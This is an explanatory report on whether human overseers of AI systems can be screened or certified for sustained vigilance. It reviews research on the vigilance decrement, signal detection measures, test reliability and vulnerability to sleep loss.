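# Can human overseers of AI be screened or certified for sustained vigilance?

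## What vigilance is and what it means to screen or certify it

Vigilance, or sustained attention, is the ability to stay ready to notice rare and unpredictable events over a long period. Radar operators, lifeguards, baggage screeners and drivers on empty motorways depend on it. So do overseers of artificial intelligence (AI), who watch or review an automated system and must intervene when it fails.

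An employer hiring someone to oversee an AI system that is nearly always right needs to know which of several seemingly competent candidates will notice when it is wrong. A test that could identify them would be valuable because people are poorly suited to the job. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that monitors are likely to disengage further as an AI system becomes more reliable, and so may be least prepared when it errs. This is plausible, but they infer it from older research on monitoring rather than from measurements of AI overseers. They also regard differences between people in attentional capacity as real and moderately stable, but do not expect screening individuals to eliminate failures.

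### Mackworth's clock

The systematic study of vigilance began with a problem among British airborne radar observers in the Second World War. They flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams, reports that the observers missed more and more of these blips as a watch went on, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked for an explanation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job.

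In Norman Mackworth's clock test, observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, which they had to report. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also varied the conditions, as Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. Observers who had to listen for a telephone while they watched did worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Others were told in advance that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this had no effect.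 Since a rest or a telephone message could reverse the decline, the observers had not lost the ability to see a double jump.

Later work has repeatedly confirmed the decrement, often on a shorter timescale. Sharpe and colleagues cite a review of occupational studies that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes among military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding staff. There are exceptions, including a study of mammogram reading. The familiar curve, steep at first and then flatter, is an average over groups, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals seldom follow it closely. They also discuss a more radical objection from the psychologist Peter Hancock, who holds that experimenters create the decrement by imposing a pointless vigil on people who never chose it. They reply that drivers of automated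 cars and military surveillance staff show similar declines in realistic settings. Hancock's point still matters for testing, because a candidate sitting a dull test and an employee doing a job that matters may have quite different reasons to stay attentive.

### Level, decline and lapses

"Vigilance" can refer to three quantities, and a person may do well on one and badly on another. The overall level of detection is the share of targets a person catches across a whole session. The decline is how much that share drops between the start and the end. A lapse is a brief failure to respond that shows up as a missed event or a very slow reaction. On the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, a reaction-time test that usually lasts ten minutes, a lapse is conventionally any response that takes half a second or more.

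Mackworth's results show why the level of performance needs to be separated from its decline over time. Thackray and Touchstone (1980), in *An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments as Correlates of Complex Visual Monitoring Performance*, report that observers who caught 92 percent of signals in the first hour averaged 87 percent over the next three, while those who began at 70 percent fell below 50. The weaker group's fall is more striking because people who scored badly in the first hour through bad luck should have improved later. Thackray and Touchstone treat the result as an early sign that one could classify people by their ability to sustain attention.

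For most employers, an overseer's level of performance matters more than how much it declines. Someone who starts at 90 percent and falls to 80 is a better overseer than someone who stays at 60. Decline may also be a poor basis for choosing between people. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that in some of their analyses a model with a separate rate of decline for each person fitted no better than one with a common rate. If people hardly differ in how fast they decline, no test can rank them on it, although the study's nine-minute task left little time for such differences to emerge.

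How much lapses matter depends on the work. An overseer who stops paying attention for three seconds may miss a warning on a live display, while someone reviewing a document can reread the line.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A count of caught errors is also a weak measure because anyone can catch every error by objecting to everything. Signal detection theory deals with this by counting false alarms as well as hits.

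The theory treats each item as giving the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty items give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The observer raises an alarm whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread, and it expresses how well the person tells faulty from sound. The formulas are short:

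d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c is the criterion. The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher c means the person demands more evidence before objecting.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 faulty and 1,000 sound outputs in each of two periods. These figures are invented, and faulty outputs would be much rarer in practice.

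| Period | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 1,000 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 80 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Later, if sensitivity has dropped | 65 | 117 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Later, if the criterion has become stricter | 65 | 18 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

In the early period, the hit rate of 80 percent and the false-alarm rate of 5 percent convert to z-scores of 0.84 and −1.64, a difference of about 2.5. Later the overseer catches 65 errors in either case, so a manager who counted only catches would see the same decline. The false alarms show whether the overseer has become worse at telling good outputs from bad (lower sensitivity) or can tell them apart as well as before but has grown reluctant to object (a stricter criterion). Skinner and Giesbrecht's central complaint in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) is that much vigilance research has relied on detection rates alone.

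Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. The dispute dates from 1963, when two of the first studies to apply signal detection theory reached opposite conclusions, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces it from there. Reviewers in the 1970s mostly favoured the criterion. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that much of this decline could be an artefact. In easy tasks people raise almost no false alarms, so the false alarm rate cannot fall much further. When the criterion tightens, hits drop while false alarms barely change, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity even though sensitivity has not changed.

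Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures as lures. The lures drew more false alarms, and when the researchers compared only responses to targets and lures, sensitivity no longer dropped, but the criterion still shifted.

The observer may also have stopped looking. A daydreaming person produces neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Newer studies try to separate the two by varying how obvious the targets are, since an attentive person should almost never miss the most obvious ones. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites the latest of these, in which McCarley and colleagues (2026) found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing but none in sensitivity. The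 evidence therefore now points away from a loss of sensitivity, at least in simple laboratory tasks. Klein and Feltmate still think it a mistake to rule out a real loss in all tasks. Demanding tasks, in which events come quickly and the observer must hold a standard in memory, have long been the most likely place to find one.

A vigilance test that scores only hits will favour candidates who object readily, and their false alarms will later waste the employer's time. A test that is too easy will produce too few false alarms to separate sensitivity from criterion. A strict criterion may also be a fairly reasonable response to the job. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies in which the psychologist Angus Craig found that people at first expect more targets than there are, then raise fewer alarms to match the true rate. An overseer of a very accurate AI system would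 have good reason to do the same.

### Why performance falls

Explanations of the vigilance decrement fall into three families. The depleted-resources account holds that monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity, which only rest restores. Grier, Warm and colleagues support this account in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They gave students a 50-minute inspection task, and the students rated its workload near the top of a standard scale and finished it distressed, which would be surprising if they had simply stopped paying attention. A rival account holds that the monotonous task provides too little stimulation, so people begin to do it mindlessly or think about something else. The third family focuses on executive control, the ability to keep attention on a chosen task. In the version that Hemmerich and colleagues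 describe, capacity stays constant and the mind wanders by default, but control over where the capacity goes weakens with time. Related theories add that people unconsciously weigh the task against other things they could be doing.

Depletion does not easily explain the results of an experiment by Robison and colleagues. They gave 595 students a nine-minute task in five blocks, with a ten-second pause after each, and showed half the students their accuracy during the pauses. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without this feedback and by 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same rest, so a resource that only rest restores should have run down in both. Nine minutes is much shorter than a working shift, however, and depletion might still matter over hours. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will ever cover all cases, and Lupiáñez and colleagues reach a similar view. Whatever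 the explanation, if feedback nearly removes the decline, an employer's test without feedback may be a poor guide to performance in a job that provides it.

### Trait, state, reliability and validity

A trait is a difference between people that persists across occasions, while a state is a condition of one person that changes between occasions or during one, such as sleepiness, boredom or the effect of an hour at the screen. Mackworth's results hint at a trait, because the observers who started well stayed ahead of those who started badly, and also at a state, because both groups got worse as the hours passed.

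Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. If a test is unreliable, many candidates would rank differently if they took it again. Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and later performance on the job. A reliable measure can still fail to predict performance. Shoe size, for example, can be measured reliably but would be useless for choosing overseers. Low reliability limits predictive validity, because scores that are mostly measurement error cannot predict anything well.

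### Four uses of a test

Employers can use a vigilance test in four ways, and evidence that supports one of them may be irrelevant to another.

Screening uses a test to decide whom to hire or assign. The candidate takes it once or twice, probably rested and keen to impress, and the employer relies on the score for months or years. That makes sense only if the test measures a stable trait that predicts job performance. An imperfect test still helps the employer if it ranks candidates somewhat better than an interview does.

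Certification is a formal statement, valid for a set period, that a person meets a required standard. It is a stronger claim than a ranking, because the best of ten applicants may still miss too many errors. Someone therefore has to decide how many misses are acceptable and show that people who reach the pass mark stay within that limit at work. They must also keep meeting the standard until the certificate expires, even on bad days.

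A fitness check before a shift measures an overseer's state that day. It can ignore differences between people and compare each overseer with their own usual score. A hiring test that works well because sleep barely affects it would be useless here. Even a good check can miss the decline that Mackworth found in the first half hour, because that decline has not begun when the overseer takes the check.

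Measuring vigilance during work requires the least forecasting. The employer mixes known errors in with the real outputs and counts how many the overseer catches. But planting errors can change the behaviour being measured. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which both hits and false alarms rose when targets were more frequent, so an overseer who meets many planted errors may become more likely to object. If the employer plants only a few, the score is very imprecise. An overseer who catches 80 percent of errors on average will catch between 13 and 19 of 20 planted ones about 95 percent of the time.

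## How much of vigilance is stable from one occasion to the next

Mackworth's better observers stayed ahead of the weaker ones for hours, but an employer who relies on a screening test needs them to stay ahead for months. Thackray and Touchstone describe two early studies, by Jenkins and by Buckner, Harabedian and McGrath, which found reliable differences between observers both within and across sessions. Buckner's team also found that people who did well on one type of vigilance task were not dependably good at another, and began to doubt that a general "vigilance" factor existed. Later work supports both findings in a weaker form.

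### Splitting the variation

To separate trait from state, researchers test the same people several times and compare how much people differ from one another with how much each person's scores vary. In the invented example below, four observers take the same vigilance test on three days, and the figures are the percentages of targets they catch.

| Observer | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
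| A | 92 | 80 | 86 | 86 |
| B | 80 | 86 | 74 | 80 |
| C | 68 | 74 | 80 | 74 |
| D | 68 | 62 | 74 | 68 |

Observer A scored 92, 80 and 86, for an average of 86. The squared gaps from that average are 36, 36 and 0, and dividing their sum by two (one less than the number of scores) gives a variance of 36. The other three observers happen to have the same variance, so the within-person part of the variance is 36.

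The four averages in the last column have a variance of 60. Some of this is luck, because an average of three scores still contains a third of the day-to-day variance, which is 12. Taking that away leaves 48 as the between-person part. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-person share of the total:

ICC = 48 / (48 + 36) = 0.57

If every observer repeated the same score each day, the ICC would be 1. With an ICC of 0.57, one day's test is a rough guide to an observer's scores on other days. An employer testing only on day 2 would have ranked B above A, and one testing only on day 3 would have ranked C above B.

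The ICC also depends on who takes the test. Suppose interviews had removed the weaker candidates, so that the between-person variance was only 12 while the daily variation stayed at 36. The ICC would drop to 0.25, although the test would be just as precise for each person as before. An ICC from a varied group of students may therefore overstate how reliably the test distinguishes between similar candidates on a shortlist.

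The within-person part mixes real changes of state with measurement error. Researchers can separate the two by splitting a single sitting into odd- and even-numbered trials. The person's mood and previous night's sleep are the same for both halves, so disagreement between them is mostly error. If the halves agree well but sittings two weeks apart do not, something about the person has changed in between.

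### Retests of rested people

In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave 255 students 24 cognitive tests and repeated them all two weeks later, normally on the same weekday and at the same hour. Two of the tests are directly relevant to vigilance. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT), students waited between two and eight seconds for a counter to start and then stopped it as fast as they could. Their score was the average of the slowest fifth of their reaction times. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), students saw a series of digits and pressed a key for every digit except 3. Their score was how much their reaction times varied.

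Within the first sitting, odd and even trials agreed closely, with a reliability of .86 for the PVT and .93 for the SART. Between sittings, the correlations were .52 for the PVT and .67 for the SART. (The ICCs that Robison and colleagues report, .66 and .81, are for the average of two sittings. For a single sitting they work out at about .49 and .68.) A test publisher who quoted only the .86 would therefore make PVT scores look much more stable over time than they are. With a correlation of .52, if an employer accepted the better half of candidates on the PVT, about a third of those accepted would score in the worse half two weeks later.

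Since the students took many tests on each day, Robison and colleagues could divide the scores further.

| Share of the variation in scores at the first sitting | PVT | SART |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, and shared with other attention tests | 32% | 46% |
| Stable, but specific to this test | 23% | 20% |
| Shared with other tests taken that day | 7% | 5% |
| Unexplained | 37% | 29% |

Across all 24 tests, state accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation that the model could explain, and the researchers conclude that it matters very little. That seems right for states that affect everything a person does on a given day, at least among students tested under such regular conditions. But it probably understates how much the day affects any one test. On the PVT, the model leaves 37 percent of the variation unexplained, and the close agreement between odd and even trials implies that only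 about 14 percent is pure error. The remaining 23 percent or so apparently came from differences that lasted throughout the sitting but were gone two weeks later. Some students may have tried harder at that test on that day. Together with the 7 percent from states that also affected other tests, roughly 30 percent of the variation in PVT scores was specific to the day, and 55 percent was stable.

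The students' slowest PVT reactions also got slower on average, from 573 to 659 milliseconds, perhaps because the novelty had worn off. A shift that affects everyone has little effect on how people rank, but it matters for certification because a fixed pass mark would have failed more of these students on the second test than on the first.

For longer gaps, Robison and colleagues cite Hermes and Stelling's analysis of pilots applying to an airline, who repeated five tests after 214 days on average. About 71 percent of the variation in scores was stable, and 5 percent was specific to the day of testing. This is encouraging for hiring tests in general, but these tests measured mental arithmetic, memory, perceptual speed and selective attention, not the ability to keep watch for long periods.

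Stability also depends heavily on which score one takes from a test. Steinborn, Langner and colleagues (2017), in *Methodology of Performance Scoring in the d2 Sustained-Attention Test*, retested 100 people after a week on a pencil-and-paper test common in Europe. People scan rows of letters for just under five minutes and strike out every d with two dashes. The number of letters they got through correlated .93 between the two sittings, and the number of targets they missed correlated .80. The number of letters they wrongly struck out correlated only .05, because people made so few of these errors (an average of 0.64 in the first sitting and 0.19 in the second) that there was almost nothing to measure. Scores for how much a person's speed varied from row to row correlated only .30 to .48.

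*Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* compiles published retests with similarly uneven results. On one attention test, average reaction time had an ICC of .85, while the percentage of hits had an ICC of .15. On the continuous performance test, a common laboratory measure of sustained attention, the correlation between sittings was .42 for missed targets and .51 to .73 for false alarms.

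The scores that repeat best tend to measure speed, which makes it harder to choose overseers, because they fail by missing errors or objecting to sound work. Error counts can also be reliable, as the count of missed targets on the d2 was, but only if the test is hard enough that people make many errors.

### What the stable part consists of

To get around the noise in single tests, psychologists look for what several tests have in common, which they call a latent variable. If people who are erratic on one test tend to be erratic on others, the overlap may reflect a shared ability. The remaining variation in scores is either specific to each test or error.

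Robison and colleagues combined scores from the PVT, the SART and a test in which people look away from a flash to catch a letter on the other side of the screen into a single attention variable. Students' scores on this variable correlated .83 across the two weeks, a much stronger correlation than for the PVT alone. But in the first session the variable also correlated .75 with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and .86 with short-term visual memory. A good part of what is stable may therefore be general mental ability, and only part of it vigilance.

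Psychologists at the University of Oregon studied how steadily people stay on task from moment to moment. In a two-hour session, 358 people did several reaction and tracking tasks, and the researchers sometimes interrupted to ask whether their minds had wandered. People whose performance was more erratic also reported more mind wandering. The correlation between the two latent variables was .44 in the original analysis and .32 in a reanalysis that cleaned the data differently. This modest correlation suggests that erratic reactions are partly due to lapses of attention and that people can partly report their lapses.

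The reanalysis also combined the two measures into a single latent variable for inconsistent attention. In a version based mainly on performance, this variable correlated −.52 with people's motivation and −.47 with how alert they felt. Everyone took part in a single session, so a person who is always inattentive would look the same as one who was tired or bored that day. A latent variable removes the noise of individual tests, but the researchers would have had to test people again on another occasion to separate a stable trait from a temporary state.

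In *Working Memory Capacity and Sustained Attention*, Unsworth and Robison propose that how intensely a person attends depends on motivation, on arousal (which varies with sleep and time of day) and on what they call intrinsic alertness, the ability to stay ready without outside prompts. The first two can change within a day. Intrinsic alertness also fluctuates from moment to moment, but they think some people control it better than others. This would help explain why the same score can reflect both a stable ability and a temporary state.

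Unsworth and Robison tested this through working memory capacity, which is roughly how much a person can hold in mind while doing something else. In four experiments, people with less capacity were slower on their worst trials when the wait for the signal was long or unpredictable. Capacity made no difference when the wait was short and always the same. This fits the idea that people differ most when they have to keep themselves ready, as they do in a quiet monitoring job. But the link is too weak for an employer to test working memory in place of vigilance. In an earlier study that Unsworth and Robison cite, the correlation between working memory and sustained attention was .27, so the two share about 7 percent of their variation. They also found only weak and inconsistent evidence that people with less capacity fell further behind as the task went on.

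### Why decline is harder to measure than level

People seemed to differ little in how fast they declined in the nine-minute feedback experiment, but they appear to differ a great deal in longer tests. *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue* describes 332 rested young adults who took a 20-minute PVT. Their reactions were on average 14.2 percent slower in the last four minutes than in the first four, but one person became 12.9 percent faster and another 101.4 percent slower.

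It is tempting to conclude that an employer should avoid people like the second. But some of this spread must be luck, because a difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the early and late scores vary equally, the reliability of the difference is:

reliability of difference = (average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose the early and late scores each have a reliability of .85 and correlate .75 with each other. Then the reliability of the decline is (.85 − .75) / (1 − .75) = .40.

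The reliability of the difference is so low because subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences between people but none of the error. If each score has a variance of 100, of which 85 reflects real differences and 15 is error, a correlation of .75 means that the two scores share 75. This shared part cancels in the subtraction, so the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 75 = 50. Errors early and late in the session are unrelated, so they add up to 30 of the 50. Only the remaining 20, or 40 percent, reflects real differences in how much people declined.

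The decline is measured less reliably the more consistently people keep their rank through the session. If the two scores correlated .85, the reliability of the decline would be zero. More precise scores would raise it. With reliabilities of .95 and the original correlation of .75, the reliability of the decline would be .80. A long test with hundreds of reaction times might be that precise, but a test that counts a handful of rare targets will not be.

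Coll-Martín, Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *The ANTI-Vea-UGR Platform*, report the expected pattern for a free online test of about 33 minutes. Most of its vigilance scores have a within-session reliability above .75 when averaged over the whole test, but the scores for decline are substantially less reliable. The researchers consider the decline scores good enough for studies with around 290 participants. Individual errors largely average out in a sample of that size, but not when an employer assesses one candidate. In preliminary results, 20 people who took the test ten times showed a similar average decline each time. This is reassuring about the test, but it doesn't show whether the same people declined most on every occasion.

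Growth-curve models make better use of the data than subtracting one score from another, because they fit a trend to each person's results over the whole session and allow for error when estimating how much the trends differ. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) applied this method to 310 students who did a ten-minute SART. Students whose accuracy fell more also reported a greater increase in mind wandering (the two trends correlated at −.48), so the differences in decline are at least partly real. Students who said they were motivated and interested became less erratic during the task than the others did, although their accuracy fell just as much. These results come from a single session, and interest in a dull task may well change by next month. The accuracy trend also rests on only 15 target digits per person, which is enough to detect a pattern among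 310 people but too few to measure any one person's decline well.

In an experiment in Almaty, Kazakhstan, researchers tried measures of this kind on individuals. The 102 volunteers, whose average age was 22, spent about 70 minutes on a lengthened version of the Attention Network Test, in which people report which way an arrow points while other arrows surround it. Each of the test's three indices is the difference between two average reaction times. Executive control is the extra time people need when the surrounding arrows point the other way. Alerting is the time they save when a warning signal appears, and orienting is the time they save when a cue shows them where to look. The researchers compared the first third of the session with the last.

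| Measure | Correlation between first and last third |
|---|---|
| Plain reaction time, without a warning | .80 |
| Executive control | .65 |
| Alerting | .31 |
| Orienting | .17 |

As with the d2, plain speed was the most stable measure. The correlation for orienting was too small to distinguish from zero. All of these figures cover little more than an hour on one day, and they would probably be lower over weeks or months.

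The alerting index was also misleading. During the session, the volunteers slowed down by 28 milliseconds when they got no warning and by 14 when they did. The index rose because the warning now saved them more time, and an assessor who looked only at the index would have mistaken growing tiredness for improved alertness. The researchers also calculated the three indices from recordings of the volunteers' brain activity. These hardly correlated with the indices from reaction times, so it is hard to know which set, if either, measures a person's attention.

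Early performance also did not show who would decline. Volunteers whose plain reactions were slow at the start did not slow down significantly more or less than the rest. On all three indices, high initial scores tended to drop and low ones tended to rise, as happens by chance when extreme scores are partly luck. Among Mackworth's observers, by contrast, the weaker ones fell further behind. His task measured missed signals and lasted much longer, so the results do not strictly conflict, but they do not support the idea that a short test can identify the people who will decline most. The researchers advise considerable caution in using the Attention Network Test to assess individuals, although they regard it as well supported for comparing groups.

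An employer should therefore score candidates on their average performance over a reasonably long test and ignore how quickly their performance declines. This loses little information, since the average already includes any decline during the test.

### One ability or several

If vigilance were a single ability, it would hardly matter which task an employer used to test it. Buckner's team doubted that it was, but Thackray and Touchstone cite several later studies that found fairly high correlations between monitoring tasks of the same type whose signals were about equally hard to tell apart.

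Correlations between less similar tasks are lower. Among the students Robison and colleagues tested, the PVT and the SART correlated .41 at the first sitting and .48 at the second. Measurement error cannot explain such low correlations, because the scores were precise enough within each sitting to allow a correlation of nearly .9. The students also took both tests on the same day, so their mood that day may have raised the correlations a little. In the Oregon data, the typical correlation between performance measures was .30. The Almaty researchers reviewed earlier experiments in which people did several vigilance tasks and put the usual range at .3 to .4.

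Vigilance seems to carry over from one task to another, but only a little. With a correlation of .4, about 63 percent of the people in the better half on one task would also be in the better half on the other, compared with 50 percent by chance. That might still be useful to an employer with many applicants, but it is far too weak to certify that a particular person who passed one vigilance test will be vigilant at a different task.

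One reason may be that "vigilance" covers different demands. Coll-Martín and colleagues separate executive vigilance, the ability to notice a rare critical signal among many harmless ones, from arousal vigilance, the ability to keep reacting quickly to whatever appears. Mackworth's clock mainly tests executive vigilance, and the PVT mainly tests arousal vigilance. Their own test measures executive vigilance with an arrow that is occasionally out of line and arousal vigilance with a countdown that people must stop. Over time, people report fewer misplaced arrows, both correctly and falsely, which suggests that they adopt a stricter criterion. Their reactions to the countdown also become slower and more variable.

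Someone who checks an AI system's answers for occasional errors depends mostly on executive vigilance. The PVT is short and well known, but it would be an odd choice for hiring that person. It is closer to the job of someone who must hit a stop button within a second or two. For checking answers, the cross-task evidence favours a test that uses similar material, with errors about as hard to spot as the real ones. The employer would still need to test people more than once, because good and bad days affect scores even when the test resembles the job.

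## Sleep loss, fatigue and fitness-for-duty tests

Sleep is the best-studied reason why the same person can do well on a vigilance test one day and badly the next. Two processes determine how alert someone is at a given hour. The need for sleep builds with every hour awake and falls during sleep, while the body clock raises alertness by day and lowers it at night, even in someone who has slept well. Alertness is lowest when a person has been awake for a long time and the body clock is also at its low point, as happens towards the end of a first night shift.

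*Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* shows how large the combined effect can be. Over three weeks, a sleep-restricted group and a control group took the PVT. At the best combination of hours awake and body-clock phase, both groups reacted in about 300 milliseconds on average. At the worst combination, the controls averaged 571 milliseconds and the sleep-restricted group averaged 2,614, which suggests that the sleep-restricted volunteers were nodding off.

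The effects of short nights also accumulate. In *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency*, lapses increased with hours awake and with each successive cycle of a disrupted sleep schedule. The younger participants lapsed more than the older ones throughout.

People differ in how strongly time awake and the body clock affect them. *Systematic individual differences in sleep homeostatic and circadian rhythm contributions* (2012) puts the standard deviation of each effect at about 60 percent of the group average. If a long day added ten lapses on average, it would add sixteen for someone one standard deviation above the average and four for someone one standard deviation below.

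### What the PVT records

People taking the PVT usually wait between two and ten seconds for each signal. The computer records every reaction time and false start. Researchers mostly report the number of lapses and the average speed. Speed is the reciprocal of reaction time, so a few very slow responses don't dominate the average.

Rested people find the test easy. Lim, Ebstein and colleagues (2012), in *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue*, tested 332 young adults for 20 minutes. They typically reacted in 264 milliseconds and lapsed between two and three times. Some people do much worse after losing sleep. Chua, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features*, analysed tests of 160 young adults who had stayed awake all night. The worst quarter averaged between 31 and 53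 lapses per ten-minute test, responding late to at least one signal in four, while the best quarter averaged between 0 and 14 lapses.

### The size of the impairment as a trait

A sleepless night added more lapses for some of those 160 young adults than for others, so an employer choosing between people cannot assume that sleep loss would affect them all equally. But one night cannot show whether the people who did badly were especially vulnerable to sleep loss or merely had a bad night.

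In *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions at least two weeks apart. In the week before two of these sessions, the volunteers spent 12 hours a day in bed to clear any sleep debt. In the week before the other, they were allowed only six. Across the two well-rested sessions, differences between people accounted for 68 percent of the variation in lapses. These differences were substantial even compared with the effect of the week of short nights, when the volunteers slept about four hours less per day. Age, sex, sleeping habits and a battery of personality questionnaires did little to predict who would do badly. Galli's *Predictors Of Interindividual Differences In Vulnerability To Neurobehavioral Consequences* likewise found that neither sleep history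 nor usual sleep patterns explained who suffered most from a run of short nights.

Later studies waited much longer between sessions. In *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures*, Chua, Yeo and colleagues (2014) kept 12 men awake for at least 26 hours on two occasions, between two and a half and 15 months apart. The men lay propped up in bed in dim light and ate a small snack every hour, so that differences in activity, light or food could not affect the results. In *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017) kept 23 people awake for 36 hours on two occasions, in one case nearly six years apart. Another 24 people twice spent five nights with only four hours in bed each night, which is closer to how most tired employees lose sleep.

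The table gives the ICC, the share of variation that comes from differences between people, for a single episode of sleep loss. Dennis and colleagues report ICCs for the average of two episodes, which are higher, so their figures are converted here to single-episode values.

| Study | Sleep loss | Time between episodes | Lapses | Speed or reaction time | Self-rated sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
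| Van Dongen and colleagues, 21 people | 36 hours awake | At least 2 weeks | .68 | not reported | .90 |
| Chua, Yeo and colleagues, 12 people | 26 hours awake | 2.5 to 15 months | .79 | .85 | .58 |
| Dennis and colleagues, 23 people | 36 hours awake | 1 month to 6 years | .69 | .79 | .74 |
| Dennis and colleagues, 24 people | Five 4-hour nights | 3 months to 8 years | .70 | .86 | .66 |

These values are well above the roughly .49 for rested students who took single PVTs two weeks apart, partly because each figure averages several tests from the same period of sleep loss, which removes much of the noise. Sleep loss also widens the differences between people's scores, which raises the ICC. Still, people surprisingly keep roughly the same rank after years in which their jobs, health and habits may well have changed. The samples are small, though, and the researchers recruited only healthy people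 with regular sleep.

A more serious qualification is that the table describes how people perform when they are short of sleep, and someone who is slow then may be slow all the time. When Chua, Yeo and colleagues adjusted for rested performance, the ICC fell to .49 for lapses and .66 for reaction time, and with only 12 men neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Dennis and colleagues instead subtracted each person's rested score. Converted as before, the ICC for the increase in lapses was .63 after total sleep loss and .56 after the short nights, but for the change in speed it was .18 and .50. Some of this drop is expected with any difference score. Van Dongen and colleagues, with more people than the 2014 study, found that stable differences in lapses remained after the adjustment. The size of a person's impairment therefore seems to be a moderately stable characteristic, but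 part of what looks like vulnerability to sleep loss is already present when people are rested.

Sleep loss also impairs nearly everyone. All 23 people whom Dennis and colleagues kept awake for 36 hours had slower average reaction times than when rested, but the increase in lapses per test ranged from 0.3 to 20. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* reports a smaller experiment with 15 young men, in which the estimated number of lapses for a less vulnerable man did not change significantly over the period of short nights.

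Vulnerability to one kind of sleep loss carries over to another. In *Trait-like vulnerability to total and partial sleep loss*, Rupp, Wesensten and Balkin tested the same people after 63 hours awake and during a week limited to three hours of sleep a night. Chua, Sullivan and colleagues consider it established that differences between people on the PVT persist across the two conditions.

It is less clear that the trait carries over from one task to another. In the 2004 study, the volunteers who lapsed most on the PVT were not necessarily those who did worst at mental arithmetic or at finding words, and the researchers concluded that alertness and mental processing were separate dimensions. Dennis and colleagues found a strong correlation (.76) between PVT lapses and a symbol-matching task after five nights of short sleep, but only a weak one (.34) after a night without sleep. Someone who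 still reacts quickly at four in the morning may therefore be no better than colleagues at spotting a faulty argument at that hour.

### Looking for vulnerability in a rested person

An employer could find out who is vulnerable to sleep loss by keeping every candidate awake for a night under supervision, but few would agree to that. An ordinary daytime test that gave the same information would be useful. Chua, Sullivan and colleagues tried to predict vulnerability from the ten-minute PVTs that their 160 young adults had taken every two hours during the day before the sleepless night.

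The researchers first sorted people by their lapses during the night. They classed the 40 with the fewest as "resilient", the 40 with the most as "vulnerable" and the 80 in between as "intermediate". From each daytime test they then calculated 426 measures, including speed, variability and the change over the ten minutes. They kept only those that were reasonably stable over three rested days, which left between 108 and 165. They used a computer search to look for the combination of these measures that best predicted each person's group. They fitted the model to four fifths of the sample and tested it on the rest, so that it was not tested on the people used to fit it, and repeated this many times.

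A single daytime test put between 65 and 76 percent of people in the right group, depending on the hour they took it. The researchers compare this with 37 percent for random guessing. But half of the sample was intermediate by definition, so an employer who called everyone intermediate would be right half the time. The test improves on that strategy too, but by a smaller margin.

On average, the models identified 28 of the 40 vulnerable people, missed 12, and wrongly flagged about 13 of the other 120. If an employer had rejected everyone the models flagged, roughly three in ten of those rejected would not have been vulnerable.

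Even these figures are probably optimistic. The search selected the measures that were most accurate in the repeated trials, so some will have been selected by luck, and the published accuracy comes from the same kind of trials on the same 160 people. The researchers also say that their results may be a best case, because the participants were young, healthy, free of caffeine and on a fixed sleep schedule. They call for a test on new and more varied people.

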